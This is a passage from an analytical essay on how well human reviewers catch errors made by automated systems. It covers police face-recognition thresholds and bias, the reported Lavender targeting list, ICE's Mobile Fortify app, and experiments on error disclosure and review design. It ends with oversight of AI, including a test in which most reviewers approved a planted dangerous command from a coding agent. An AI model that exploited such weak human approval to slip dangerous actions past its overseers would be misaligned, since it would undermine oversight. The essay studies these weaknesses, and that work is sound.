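| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The gap between white volunteers and the others at 0.80 is far too large to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain. The standard error of the false positive rate for white volunteers is as large as the rate itself, which suggests that one volunteer produced all of that group's false positives. News reports that the rate for Black women was almost 100 times the rate for white women are therefore based on very few errors among white women.

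A threshold of 0.90 removed the false positives but made the misses unequal across racial groups. The software failed to find 13 percent of the Black volunteers in the database, 9 percent of the white volunteers and 2 percent of the Asian volunteers.

False positives harm people whose photographs are already in the database, since they are the ones who become suspects. The laboratory estimated who they would be if the people police searched for had the same mix of sex and ethnicity as people arrested. At a threshold of 0.70, Asian men would be 27 percent of the wrong top candidates, although they were about 7 percent of those arrested. White men would be 29 percent, although they were 69 percent of those arrested. (The test database had equal numbers from each group, unlike the real one, so these shares are only a guide.)

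Real searches are also harder, because police images are often poor and the national database is about a hundred times larger than the test one.

### A higher threshold for about a month

The Home Office minister Sarah Jones said in *Police* (2026), a written answer to Parliament, that her department received the first findings in March 2024. Wilding and Boffey, who saw internal documents, report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, then ordered a higher threshold that greatly reduced the bias.

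The council reversed the order the following month, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The share of searches that returned a potential match had fallen from 56 to 14 percent. British police ran more than 250,000 searches in 2024, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*. At that rate, about 9,000 fewer searches a month would have returned a potential match. According to the council's documents, the change reduced bias but had "a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness".

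The 56 and 14 percent figures include every search that returned somebody, right or wrong, so the drop doesn't show how many correct matches police lost. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about 7 percent of true matches, but police lost three-quarters of their results. Probably many of those lost results were wrong, and police images were also much worse than the test photographs, so more true matches fell below the new threshold.

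The test results also suggest a compromise threshold of 0.85. Across 1,000 searches for people in the database and 1,000 for people who aren't, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 loses 16 true matches and avoids 25 false positives. Raising it again to 0.90 loses another 55 true matches and avoids only 2 more false positives. Unless a missed match is clearly worse than a false lead, 0.85 is the best of the three on good photographs. The best threshold for stills from a shop camera could be quite different, and finding it would require separate tests.

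The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police now use, but it may be about 0.80 or lower. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the tests reports that the operational setting finds the right person in over 99 percent of searches when that person is in the database. In the laboratory's test, the system achieved that rate at thresholds in this range, where the false positive rates differ most between groups.

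Outsiders learned of the problem much later. The data protection regulator, the ICO, found out only in late November 2025. Its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) calls this disappointing, given the ICO's regular contact with the Home Office and police. The public found out on 4 December.

The Home Office defends the system by saying that a trained user and an investigator look at every potential match and seek other evidence before anyone acts on it. The laboratory didn't test these safeguards because human review was outside its remit. After the findings, police reissued their guidance to remind users of the safeguards. Going by the *Summary*'s description, this was another general warning. The *Summary* doesn't mention giving reviewers the error rates for each group or more time to check the matches most likely to be wrong.

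### What changed in 2026

In a second answer titled *Police*, Jones (2026) told Parliament in March that one chief constable sets the threshold for every force and has to balance fairness between groups against the "operational imperative to find true matches".

Better software could make that balance much easier to strike. The Home Office has bought an algorithm from another company, Idemia. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* reports that in the laboratory's tests, the algorithm found every true match and produced no false positives for any group across a range of thresholds. In March, police had not yet tried it in real searches. Police had also been running version 5.5 of Cognitec's software when 5.9 was available, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*.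 Cognitec's marketing manager says the upgrades greatly reduced bias, though she has an interest in saying so.

Essex Police paused its live face recognition cameras after identifying possible accuracy and bias problems, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). Pausing live cameras may be easier than giving up searches of the national database, which detectives use to investigate past crimes.

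As of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database, but evidence of harm then began to appear. In January 2026, Thames Valley Police arrested Alvi Choudhury, and an officer told him that he didn't need to raise the case as "wider organisational learning" because a strategic review was already under way. Wilding and Booth report that South Wales Police paid damages the same month to a Black man whom officers had wrongly arrested after a face match and held for 13 hours.

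In November 2026 the police inspectorate reported on how forces use retrospective facial recognition. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises Guardian coverage, some investigators didn't know that a match was intelligence, not evidence, some didn't make enough other enquiries before acting, and in a few cases officers relied too heavily on the match. The Home Office had been counting on investigators to avoid these mistakes. A week earlier, the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) had set out the government's plans for a new law and an independent body with powers to enforce standards.

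### Lavender and twenty seconds per name

In a much more serious case, from the war in Gaza, the reported mistakes led to people's deaths. In April 2024 +972 Magazine, an online publication run by Palestinians and Israelis, reported that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark suspected militants for bombing. The system gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, and at one point its list held as many as 37,000 people, according to Fortune (2024).

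The magazine's sources said that officers knew the system was wrong in about 10 percent of cases. One described himself as a "rubber stamp" who spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to make sure it was a man, according to a copy of the article in the AI Incident Database. The sources said the list was too long, and most people on it too unimportant, for more thorough checks.

If one name in ten was wrong, a list of 37,000 contained 3,700 people who shouldn't have been on it. Checking the whole list would take one officer about 206 hours at 20 seconds per name, or more than 6,000 hours at ten minutes per name. The check only established whether the person was a man, so it could catch a mistake only if the system had marked a woman. An officer who took the 10 percent figure seriously could not have acted on it in the time available.

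The Israeli military disputes this account. It denied using AI to identify suspected terrorists, though it didn't deny that Lavender exists, and said that such systems are "merely tools for analysts", as Tara John reported for CNN. In a statement to the Guardian, quoted in GZERO Media's *Israel's Lavender*, it called Lavender "simply a database". It also said that analysts "must conduct independent examinations" of whether each target is lawful, according to The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza*. The sources described what analysts did in practice, which can differ from what the rules require, as the American arrests show.

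Nobody outside the military has established the error rate, the review times or how many names led to strikes. The report relies on six unnamed intelligence officers, and Fortune could not verify what they said. According to The Washington Times (2024), the Guardian received the same six officers' accounts before publication, so its coverage isn't independent confirmation. Human Rights Watch's *Gaza* says the military had not answered detailed questions the organisation sent in May 2024.

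### A match that outranks a birth certificate

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses a phone app called Mobile Fortify to identify people from their faces. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, says ICE officials told him that a match is a "definitive" determination of a person's status. According to his statement, quoted by Common Dreams, an officer may then ignore a birth certificate that shows the person is American.

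This is a lawmaker's account of what officials said, not a published ICE policy. The Lawyers’ Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Investigating ICE’s Use of Mobile Fortify* describes a lawsuit to obtain records of how officers use the app. An official document that journalists obtained from the Department of Homeland Security describes the app's technical details and intended function. According to the summary in the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*, the officer photographs the person first and can take fingerprints if the face search finds no match. A fingerprint could then identify someone whom the face search missed, but it wouldn't expose a false match, because the officer would already have a name.

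Customs and Border Protection, which developed the app, doesn't treat a match as final and checks federal identity documents when there is a problem with one, according to EPIC's *Coalition Letter on ICE Mobile Fortify* (2025). The letter's signers knew of no other American police agency with a policy like the one attributed to ICE. One of the border agency's officials testified that the app gave two wrong names for a detained woman in Oregon, according to 404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice*.

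Even a very accurate app wouldn't justify ignoring documents. Suppose 95 percent of its matches are right (odds of 19 to 1), and a person produces papers that they would be 50 times more likely to have if the match were wrong. The chance that the match is right then falls to about 28 percent. Some papers are forged or borrowed and deserve less weight, but an officer can't work out how much less if the rule allows her to disregard them all.

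### Did they ignore the rate or accept it?

When an organisation keeps using a system after learning its error rate, outsiders cannot tell from that alone whether it ignored the rate or decided the errors were worth accepting because a stricter system would let more offenders go free.

British police raised the threshold soon after they learned of the bias, then changed it back when they saw the drawbacks. They were also under pressure to search more. In 2025 the inspectorate urged forces to "fully exploit" face searches and to run one before closing any investigation. A missed match can leave a violent man free, while a false lead does little harm if a reviewer rejects it.

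But the police needed to know how much harm false leads would do before they could sensibly accept more of them. The reported complaints were about lost leads and didn't include a count of how many were correct. The police also had no test of how well their reviewers caught false leads. The biometrics commissioner, William Webster, has warned that forces buy such technology without fully understanding it (*Police buying biometric technology 'without understanding it'*, Police Professional, 2026). It seems most likely that the police knowingly accepted more false leads without knowing how many innocent people would be affected.

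The harm from missed matches can justify a low threshold. It is a weaker justification for a 20-second review, since a longer one mainly takes more staff time and could save innocent lives. It is weaker still for ignoring a birth certificate that someone presents. If the accounts of Lavender and Mobile Fortify are accurate, their rules look less like a considered trade-off than the British threshold does.

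Records from the time of the decision would help settle the matter, especially any estimate of how many true matches and false leads each threshold would produce. British police could still make that estimate by taking old searches where they now know who the person was and rerunning them at both thresholds.

It would also help to see how an organisation responds when the error rate changes. One that has weighed a 10 percent rate should act differently at 30 percent, for example by raising the threshold or giving reviewers more time, while one that is ignoring the rate will carry on as before. The same test applies when rates differ between groups. A police force that had weighed the laboratory's figures would have good reason to check a match to a Black woman more thoroughly than a match to a white man.

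## Which kinds of disclosure and review help people catch more errors?

Checking a match more closely helps only if it gives reviewers something they lacked. Some measures make reviewers more cautious, so they reject more matches, both right and wrong. Others help them tell right matches from wrong ones, or keep their judgment independent of the system's. Better ways of stating an error rate mostly change how cautious reviewers are. The most promising results come from skilled examiners and from averaging judgments that people and software made separately, though almost all the evidence comes from tests rather than casework.

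### Four ways to state an error rate

In the million-person search worked out earlier, the software had a false match rate of one in a million, and 68 percent of its candidates were wrong. A reviewer could learn about this in several ways. (The figure for blurred stills is invented.)

| Kind of figure | What the reviewer reads | What she still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Overall rate | "It wrongly matches one pair of strangers in a million" | How many comparisons the search made, how likely the culprit is to be in the database, and whether this image is typical |
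| Rate for cases like this one | "On stills this blurred, it wrongly matches one pair in 100,000" | How many comparisons the search made and how likely the culprit is to be in the database |
| Predictive value | "32 percent of such matches are right" | Whether this match is one of them |
| Natural frequency | "Of 100 such matches, 68 are wrong" | Whether this match is one of them |

The drone experiment by Du and colleagues compares different kinds of rate most directly. When the more accurate of its two detectors gave no alarm, it was right 97 percent of the time. Students who knew the predictive values accepted the lack of an alarm without checking in 91 percent of cases, compared with 80 percent for those who knew the overall accuracy and 60 percent for those who knew the hit and correct rejection rates. Each student had first calculated their kind of rate from an example until they got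 it right, so they probably understood it. But all three groups judged about 90 percent of scenes correctly, so the predictive values spared people unnecessary checks without helping them catch more errors.

Natural frequencies are counts of cases, and they make Bayes' rule much easier to apply. In the airport example, suppose 100 of 10,000 bags contain a threat. A scanner that is right 95 percent of the time flags 95 of those bags and 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so only 95 of the 590 alarms (16 percent) are correct. Du and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people reasoned more accurately with counts than with probabilities, but they did not test counts in their own study.

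Once somebody has calculated the predictive value, "68 in 100 are wrong" contains the same information as "32 percent are right". That may be why Schuler's participants handled alarms similarly whether they read percentages or frequencies. Neither experiment tested whether putting the wrong matches first makes people more careful.

A predictive value can also hide large differences between cases. If half of all searches were for people in the database, the National Physical Laboratory's results for the British police algorithm at a threshold of 0.80 imply that about 3 in 100 leads would be wrong overall, compared with about 9 in 100 in searches for Black women. A reviewer who knew only the average would trust the leads from searches for Black women too much.

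Printing a better figure takes almost no effort, but calculating it can be hard because police rarely know how often the culprit is in the database. Researchers have compared these formats only in the laboratory.

### Putting the reliability inside the display

People easily forget a figure on a training slide, so designers have tried showing it in the system's answer. In a Canadian defence experiment, Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson used the simulated rifle aid that identifies friendly soldiers. They showed its reliability either as a pie chart or as a mesh that became fainter and more broken as reliability fell, and placed the display either within the aid's answer or apart from it. Bryant reports that the mesh increased sensitivity, and that people relied on the aid more appropriately when the display was within the answer.

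The second result makes sense, because people saw how much to trust the answer whenever they read it. The first is more surprising, since an average rate doesn't show which answers are wrong. Perhaps people could read the mesh quickly, which left them more attention for the target. The experiment compared the displays only with one another, so we can't tell from it whether any of them works better than stating the rate beforehand. In a 2017 sonar experiment by Fletcher and colleagues, rings showing how likely a target was didn't seem to help people tell targets from noise.

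A new display costs some design work and screen space. The evidence for this one comes from a simulation.

### Explanations and confidence labels

Explaining a system's advice can improve how people use it without helping them catch the system's mistakes. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) had 131 students choose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions. A decision aid recommended the right vehicle 75 percent of the time. It showed little of its reasoning for half of the missions. For the rest, it showed which hazards it had counted and how much each had changed its scores, so anyone who compared this with the map could spot a missing hazard or a wrong number.

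About half of the students also saw a confidence label on each of the aid's recommendations. They knew that "highly confident" meant 90 percent and "somewhat confident" meant 60 percent, so the label worked as an error rate for similar cases.

| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little explanation | 86% | 72% | 1.81 |
| Full explanation | 91% | 73% | 2.15 |
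| No confidence label | 88% | 73% | 1.99 |
| Confidence label | 89% | 72% | 1.98 |
| "Somewhat confident" advice | 87% | 74% | 1.87 |
| "Highly confident" advice | 91% | 64% | 1.80 |

The full explanation helped people recognise good advice, and they made correct decisions roughly one second faster, but the share of wrong advice they rejected barely changed. The confidence label made people appropriately more cautious when the aid was less sure, but they caught no more errors overall than people without a label. If rejecting good advice were as bad as accepting wrong advice, they would have scored higher by trusting "highly confident" advice even more, but they would have caught fewer of its errors.

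Other experiments with case-by-case confidence have had mixed results. Tatasciore and colleagues describe a 2006 study in which McGuirl and Sarter tested pilots dealing with ice in flight. Pilots who could see the aid's current confidence showed less automation bias than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. But many of them habitually rejected all low-confidence advice, even when it was right.

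Explanations may help least with the systems that people trust most. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023), 193 people did a similar task with an aid that was 65 or 90 percent reliable. They received only general warnings that errors were "relatively common" or "may occasionally" happen. With a partial explanation, people accepted less of the weaker aid's good advice than of the better aid's, and a full explanation removed that difference. But even with a full explanation, people rejected 76 percent of the weaker aid's wrong advice and only 65 percent of the better aid's. The extra detail didn't help them catch the better aid's errors, since people with a partial explanation rejected 67 percent of its wrong advice.

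Gegoff and colleagues suggest that people looked less carefully at the explanation when the aid was usually right, but the study did not track where people looked. The drop from 76 to 65 percent is only moderately strong evidence.

These results may not apply to face recognition. The students could check the aid's arithmetic against a map, but a reviewer can't check the numbers in a face recognition template against the features of a face. Explanations also take work to design and, like confidence labels, have mostly been studied in simulations.

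### Judging before seeing the answer

Reviewers can also record their own judgment before they see the system's. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020), 376 volunteers rated how similar pairs of faces were. Some saw a label giving an earlier decision about each pair. The label influenced their ratings by about the same amount whether they believed it came from a computer or a person.

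The three preregistered experiments in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* compared showing advice from the start with several ways of delaying it. Two let people ask for a verdict or a similarity rating, and the third showed the advice only if it contradicted the person's first decision. That last arrangement draws attention to disagreements and avoids giving false reassurance when a person and the system make the same mistake, but it can't correct that mistake.

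In the experiment by Hua and colleagues, people's first answers contradicted 45 percent of the system's wrong verdicts, but after seeing the verdicts they overruled only 27 percent. Letting the first answers stand would have caught another 18 percent of the wrong verdicts, but it would also have raised the share of right verdicts overruled from 17 to 33 percent. Sending every disagreement to a specialist would have kept some of those right verdicts from being overruled, but the specialist would have had to examine about a third of all pairs, and the system was wrong in only one in ten of those.

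Recording a first judgment takes little extra time for a single pair, but on a long candidate list the reviewer would have to judge every face before seeing which one the software preferred.

### Hiding the score and the rank

A score can influence reviewers even when they have no verdict to follow. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* reports an experiment in which people compared an image of an unknown man with three candidates. In one task, the researchers randomly assigned the candidates "biometric confidence scores" of 98, 90 and 84. In another, they gave the candidates invented details, such as a conviction for similar crimes or proof that the man was in prison at the time. Both the scores and the details biased how people saw the faces and what they decided. The candidate with a score of 98 always came first, so we can't tell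 whether the score or the rank mattered more.

Mueller and colleagues give the opposite advice, recommending that users always see the similarity score. In their experiment, people who saw only "match" or "mismatch" were too confident about pairs close to the threshold.

The two recommendations suit different jobs. Mueller's participants were making a final decision about one pair of faces, and the score was real evidence. An analyst giving an independent opinion on a candidate list shouldn't see the score or rank first, because her opinion would then partly repeat them. Whoever makes the final decision can look at the score and rank afterwards. Shuffling the list slows the review, since the right person, if present, is usually near the top of the original ranking.

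### A second examiner who doesn't know the first verdict

A second examination is weaker if the examiner already knows the result of the first. In *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*, people's answers leaned towards those of a fictitious earlier viewer who was described as exceptionally good at recognising faces. Howard's volunteers were swayed as much by a person's decision as by a computer's, so a second human who can see the first one's decision isn't much of a safeguard.

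Blind examination takes at least one more examiner's time, and more if the second examiner also reviews rejected matches. The best evidence for it is the FBI-backed fingerprint test, in which no two examiners made the same false identification. The examiners were professionals, but they were not working on real cases.

### Averaging separate judgments

A computer can combine separate judgments without anyone seeing anyone else's. Researchers had combined human and machine judgments of faces by 2007. *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (Phillips, Yates and colleagues, 2018) was the first study to do so with professional examiners, and it used simple averages.

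People rate each pair from −3 (confident that the faces belong to different people) to +3 (confident that they belong to the same person). The software's scores use another scale, so the researchers first stretch them to fit:

rescaled score = (score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score) × (highest rating − lowest rating) + lowest rating.

If the software's scores on a test run from 0.2 to 0.8, a score of 0.7 becomes +2. If an examiner rates the same pair −3, the average is −0.5, so her strong doubt reverses the software's result. A milder doubt of −1 would leave the average at +0.5 and the result unchanged.

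The 2018 study measured accuracy on 20 difficult pairs using the AUC, on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The median was 0.93 for 57 forensic face examiners and 0.68 for 31 students, and the best algorithm scored 0.96. Averaging one examiner's ratings with that algorithm's scores gave a median of 1.0, higher than averaging two examiners' ratings. Without software, reaching 1.0 took four examiners. Ten students' combined ratings scored 0.88, below the median for examiners working alone.

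Such teams may still make mistakes at work, even with a median of 1.0. Only eight of the 20 pairs showed different people, so the test was unlikely to reveal a rare false match.

Later results support averaging but show that the choice of partner matters. In their 2025 analysis, Phillips and colleagues compared two ways of averaging human judgments with the algorithm's. The first included everyone, and the second included only people whose accuracy was close to the algorithm's. The mean AUC hardly differed, at 0.962 and 0.969, but the lowest AUC rose from 0.874 to 0.947 with the second method because the algorithm's decision replaced that of the weakest people. Carefully chosen pairs of humans did about as well on that test, while random pairs did much worse.

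Averaging works best when people and software make different mistakes. Towler, Dunn and colleagues (2023), in *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, found that they often do. Among pairs showing different people, those that looked more alike to humans tended to get slightly lower similarity scores from ten face recognition networks. But the test included only seven such pairs, and they were not false matches that software had picked from millions of faces. False matches that pass a strict threshold are more likely to fool both people and software. The software's scores for them are also all high, so averaging would probably help less than in these tests.

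The arithmetic is easy, but an organisation first needs to measure each reviewer's accuracy. It also has to accept that the reviewer no longer has the final say, which may conflict with rules that require a human decision. The evidence comes from researchers who combined answers after a test, not from police or border staff using the method.

### Trained examiners

Skilled people are better at telling right matches from wrong ones. Towler and colleagues gave an international proficiency test of 20 face comparisons to several groups.

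| Group | Accuracy (AUC × 100) |
|---|---|
| Forensic laboratories, deciding as teams | 97.4 |
| Forensic examiners, working alone | 91.0 |
| Super-recognisers | 88.0 |
| Face recognition networks | 87.6 |
| Untrained people | 76.2 |

Super-recognisers are people who are naturally exceptional at recognising faces, and some police forces recruit them. They were about as accurate as examiners, but their mistakes were more dangerous. Nearly a third of their errors were confident "same person" answers about two different people, while the examiners made no errors of that kind. Examiners also answered "inconclusive" 9.1 percent of the time, compared with 0.3 percent for super-recognisers. Super-recognisers from a police unit leaned towards "same person" even more than those from the public, so police work alone doesn't seem to make people more cautious.

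*Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers* (Hahn, Tang and colleagues, 2022) also found that super-recognisers mostly gave high-confidence ratings, while examiners used the whole scale and agreed with one another more. Both groups had some insight into their own accuracy.

The main drawback of using examiners is the time they take. They reported spending an average of 8.7 hours on the 20 comparisons, or about 26 minutes each, while super-recognisers spent 1.1 hours in total. If each of the 25,000 monthly searches of Britain's police database produced one comparison, examiners would need almost 11,000 hours a month, the work of about 70 full-time staff. Hurrying them would make them less useful. In an earlier test, examiners did no better than students when they had two seconds to look at each pair, and did better only when they had thirty.

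Police could reserve examiners for matches that might lead to an arrest and have faster reviewers screen the rest. Towler and colleagues propose a similar process in which super-recognisers screen candidates, examiners judge the likely matches independently, and a second algorithm checks the result. They haven't tested the full process. The proficiency test was more realistic than most laboratory studies because examiners used their usual tools and procedures, but they knew they were being tested.

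### Planted cases with feedback

Another remedy comes from airport baggage screening, where software inserts the image of a weapon into the X-ray of a real bag and afterwards shows the screener whether she spotted it. A police force could similarly add known false matches to a reviewer's queue and then tell her which ones she had accepted.

Planted cases would give reviewers the feedback they rarely get at work. They might also keep people alert when real errors are rare, as at a passport desk. But in Papesh and Goldinger's experiment, people missed nearly half of the mismatches even when they made up one pair in ten, so planting one in a hundred may not be enough. Reviewers of police searches, by contrast, already see many wrong candidates but never find out which ones were wrong.

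The organisation would also learn its reviewers' error rates, which it needs for averaging. If a reviewer accepted 21 of 100 planted false matches, her true error rate would probably lie between about 13 and 29 percent. The planted cases should be close lookalikes that the software matched at its working threshold, rather than random strangers.

Planting test matches among the real ones takes up reviewers' time and may make them reject more true matches. It also requires a reliable way to withdraw each planted match before an officer acts on it. Airports use the method in daily work, so it is practical, but even if it helps screeners find weapons in bags, it may not help reviewers check faces.

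### Choosing software whose mistakes people can see

An organisation buying software can test both how many false matches each algorithm makes and how well people detect them. Edakoth's volunteers were better at rejecting some algorithms' false matches than those of other, about equally accurate algorithms, so a buyer might get a safer combination of software and reviewer without accepting more errors from the software.

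Buyers would have to run an extra test with human reviewers before each purchase or major update, using enough pairs of faces to give a stable result. The existing evidence comes from untrained volunteers and a few pairs per algorithm, so it is a reason to run such a test but is not yet enough to choose a product.

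## What does this imply for human oversight of other AI judgments?

A radiologist who reads an X-ray with an AI's prediction beside it has much the same job as someone who checks a face match, and so does a programmer who decides whether to let an AI agent delete a file. Studies of these jobs suggest that knowing how accurate an AI is doesn't make people good at deciding when to follow it. But some of these reviewers have an advantage over a detective checking a face match, because they can test the AI's output or look up its source.

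### Doctors with an AI's prediction

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists diagnose chest X-rays from past patients. For some X-rays, the radiologists saw an AI's estimate of the probability that each condition was present. Beforehand, they all read how accurate the AI had been in tests, looked at 50 examples of its output and answered questions about the instructions. The accuracy figure and the probabilities for individual cases gave them far more information than the police officers had.

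The AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions didn't improve their accuracy on average, even though their estimates moved about 18 percent closer to the AI's. (The researchers measured accuracy by agreement with a panel of five specialists, since most of these conditions have no definitive test.) The predictions helped radiologists when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, but made them less accurate when the AI was unsure or when they were already confident, usually correctly, that nothing was wrong.

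To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a version of Bayes' rule that allows for mistakes:

odds after seeing the AI = (likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction)^b × (radiologist's own odds)^d.

Here b is the weight a person gives the AI's prediction, and d is the weight they give their own opinion. Both equal 1 when the person weighs the two correctly. The radiologists' d was close to 1 but their b was lower, so they gave the AI too little weight compared with their own opinion. They also treated its prediction as independent of what they had seen, although both came from the same X-ray.

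The second mistake is counting the same evidence twice. Suppose a radiologist notices a faint shadow and puts the odds of disease at 1 to 3. The AI's prediction has a likelihood ratio of 4 on its own, but it relies mostly on the same shadow, so it should multiply her odds by only 1.5, which gives a 33 percent chance of disease. If she treats the prediction as independent evidence, she multiplies her odds by 4, arrives at 57 percent, and may order treatment for a healthy patient.

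A disclosed error rate could help reviewers judge how much weight to give the AI, but it can't show how much the AI's evidence overlaps with their own. According to the model, giving the AI too little weight wastes some of its value but never makes decisions worse than they would be without it. Ignoring the overlap can make decisions worse, so a radiologist who learns that the AI is very accurate may do more harm by trusting it.

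The patient's clinical history, which the AI had not used, improved the radiologists' accuracy by only about 4 percent. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists learn to combine the evidence better, most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist who sees the AI's answer.

*Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026), a new analysis of the same experiment, found that radiologists who were less accurate without the AI tended to gain more from it. Among equally accurate radiologists, those whose confidence better matched their accuracy tended to gain more. These are only correlations, but they suggest that reviewers need to know their own error rate as well as the system's.

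Wrong advice was also harmful in other medical experiments. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists classified 24 cases before and after seeing an AI's advice. Correct advice raised their accuracy by 3 percentage points and incorrect advice lowered it by 7. At those rates, the advice has to be right more than 70 percent of the time to improve accuracy overall. Clinicians in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* were right 62.5 percent of the time when the tool was right and 40 percent when it was wrong. They felt somewhat more confident with the tool switched on, but their confidence didn't vary with its accuracy.

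The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found evidence that experts and more self-confident people are less likely to follow incorrect AI advice.

Doctors also don't accept every AI result. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) followed 389 radiologists at a large hospital system, who read 117,063 scans for blood clots in the lungs. They agreed with 97 percent of the AI's negative results but only 84 percent of its positive ones. Doubting the positives more could be sensible if few scans show a clot, because more of the positives would then be false, as with the airport scanner's alarms. The agreement rates alone can't show whether the radiologists rejected the right ones.

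In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 175 students played clinicians who classified tissue samples with an AI's help. One group was told that the AI was wrong 20 percent of the time, another that it was correct 80 percent of the time, and a third group was told nothing about its accuracy. The study reports that warning people about errors made them less likely to adopt the AI's bias. In face matching, however, *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* found no advantage in revealing the AI's accuracy.

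Differences between the two tasks may explain the different results. Students had to judge whether dark or light cells were more common in tissue samples, so a student who suspected an error could often see it. Someone who doubts a face match may look again and still see the same resemblance.

### Better than people, worse than the better of the two

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and the two together. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that, across these experiments, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations but fell 0.23 standard deviations short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

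*Confirmation bias* (2025) summarises important differences behind the average. Human-AI combinations did worse than the better partner in decision tasks, such as classifying an image, but gained in tasks where people created something. The combination beat both partners when people were better than the AI, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The overall loss disappeared when the analysis covered only studies from 2022 and 2023.

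Newer evidence suggests that the problem persists, though that last result might imply it was going away. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a review that AI agents keep up to date, covers generative AI, which produces text and images. Its studies hardly overlap with Vaccaro's, yet it found the same pattern. People working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone.

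These comparisons set a high standard, because an organisation doesn't always know beforehand whether the person or the AI will do better. They also measure average performance, while oversight is often meant to prevent a few very harmful errors. A reviewer who overrules ten correct loan decisions and stops one wrongful arrest lowers the average but may be worth having. Still, a rule that adds a reviewer to a more accurate AI needs to be justified by the harmful errors the reviewer would prevent, because two judges aren't always better than one.

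Practice might help people do better. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examines Vaccaro's studies and argues that researchers should test whether people can learn to work with an AI, for instance from feedback on their decisions.

### What a language model's error rate leaves out

Independent testers now publish how often each language model guesses instead of declining to answer. No one seems to have published an experiment that shows users this rate and measures whether they check more of the model's answers.

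A model's guessing rate is also easy to misread, for the same reason as a false match rate. Suppose one model can't answer 10 of a user's 100 questions and guesses wrongly on 5 of them, a guessing rate of 50 percent. Another can't answer 50 and also guesses wrongly on 5, a rate of 10 percent. If both are right about everything else, 5 of the first model's 95 answers are wrong (5 percent), compared with 5 of the second model's 55 (9 percent). The second model's answers are less reliable even though its guessing rate is much lower. To decide how much to check, a user needs to know what share of a model's answers are wrong on questions like hers.

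Many people check little of what AI produces. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites a survey by the accounting firm EY in which fewer than one in three users said they verify AI-generated content. In another survey, by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, 66 percent of employees said they rely on AI output without checking it, and over half reported mistakes at work as a result. Both surveys are based on self-reports, and some unchecked answers surely didn't matter.

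The errors can also be hard to anticipate. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes a 2023 experiment in which management consultants using a language model completed 12 percent more tasks and worked 25 percent faster on tasks within the model's abilities. On a task just beyond those abilities, consultants using it were 19 percentage points less likely to be correct than those without it. Models have improved greatly since then, but a user still can't assume that a model that handles one task well will handle a similar one.

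However, a user who does check has better tools than a detective. She can run a program to see whether it works, open the article that a model cites, or redo a calculation. These checks can give a different result from the model's, unlike a second look at two similar faces. But nobody can look up whether a forecast or strategic advice is right, and a program can pass its tests and still contain a serious flaw.

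### Approving what an agent does

AI agents carry out tasks on a computer and may ask for permission as they work. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97 percent of such requests. That rate alone doesn't show that users are careless, because if one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 percent.

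In a more informative test, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, once in each session, replaced a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) rejected it. They rejected about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

If people approve 97 percent of ordinary requests and 86 percent of dangerous ones, their approval multiplies the odds that a command is safe by only about 1.1. (This is rough, because the two figures come from different groups of people.)

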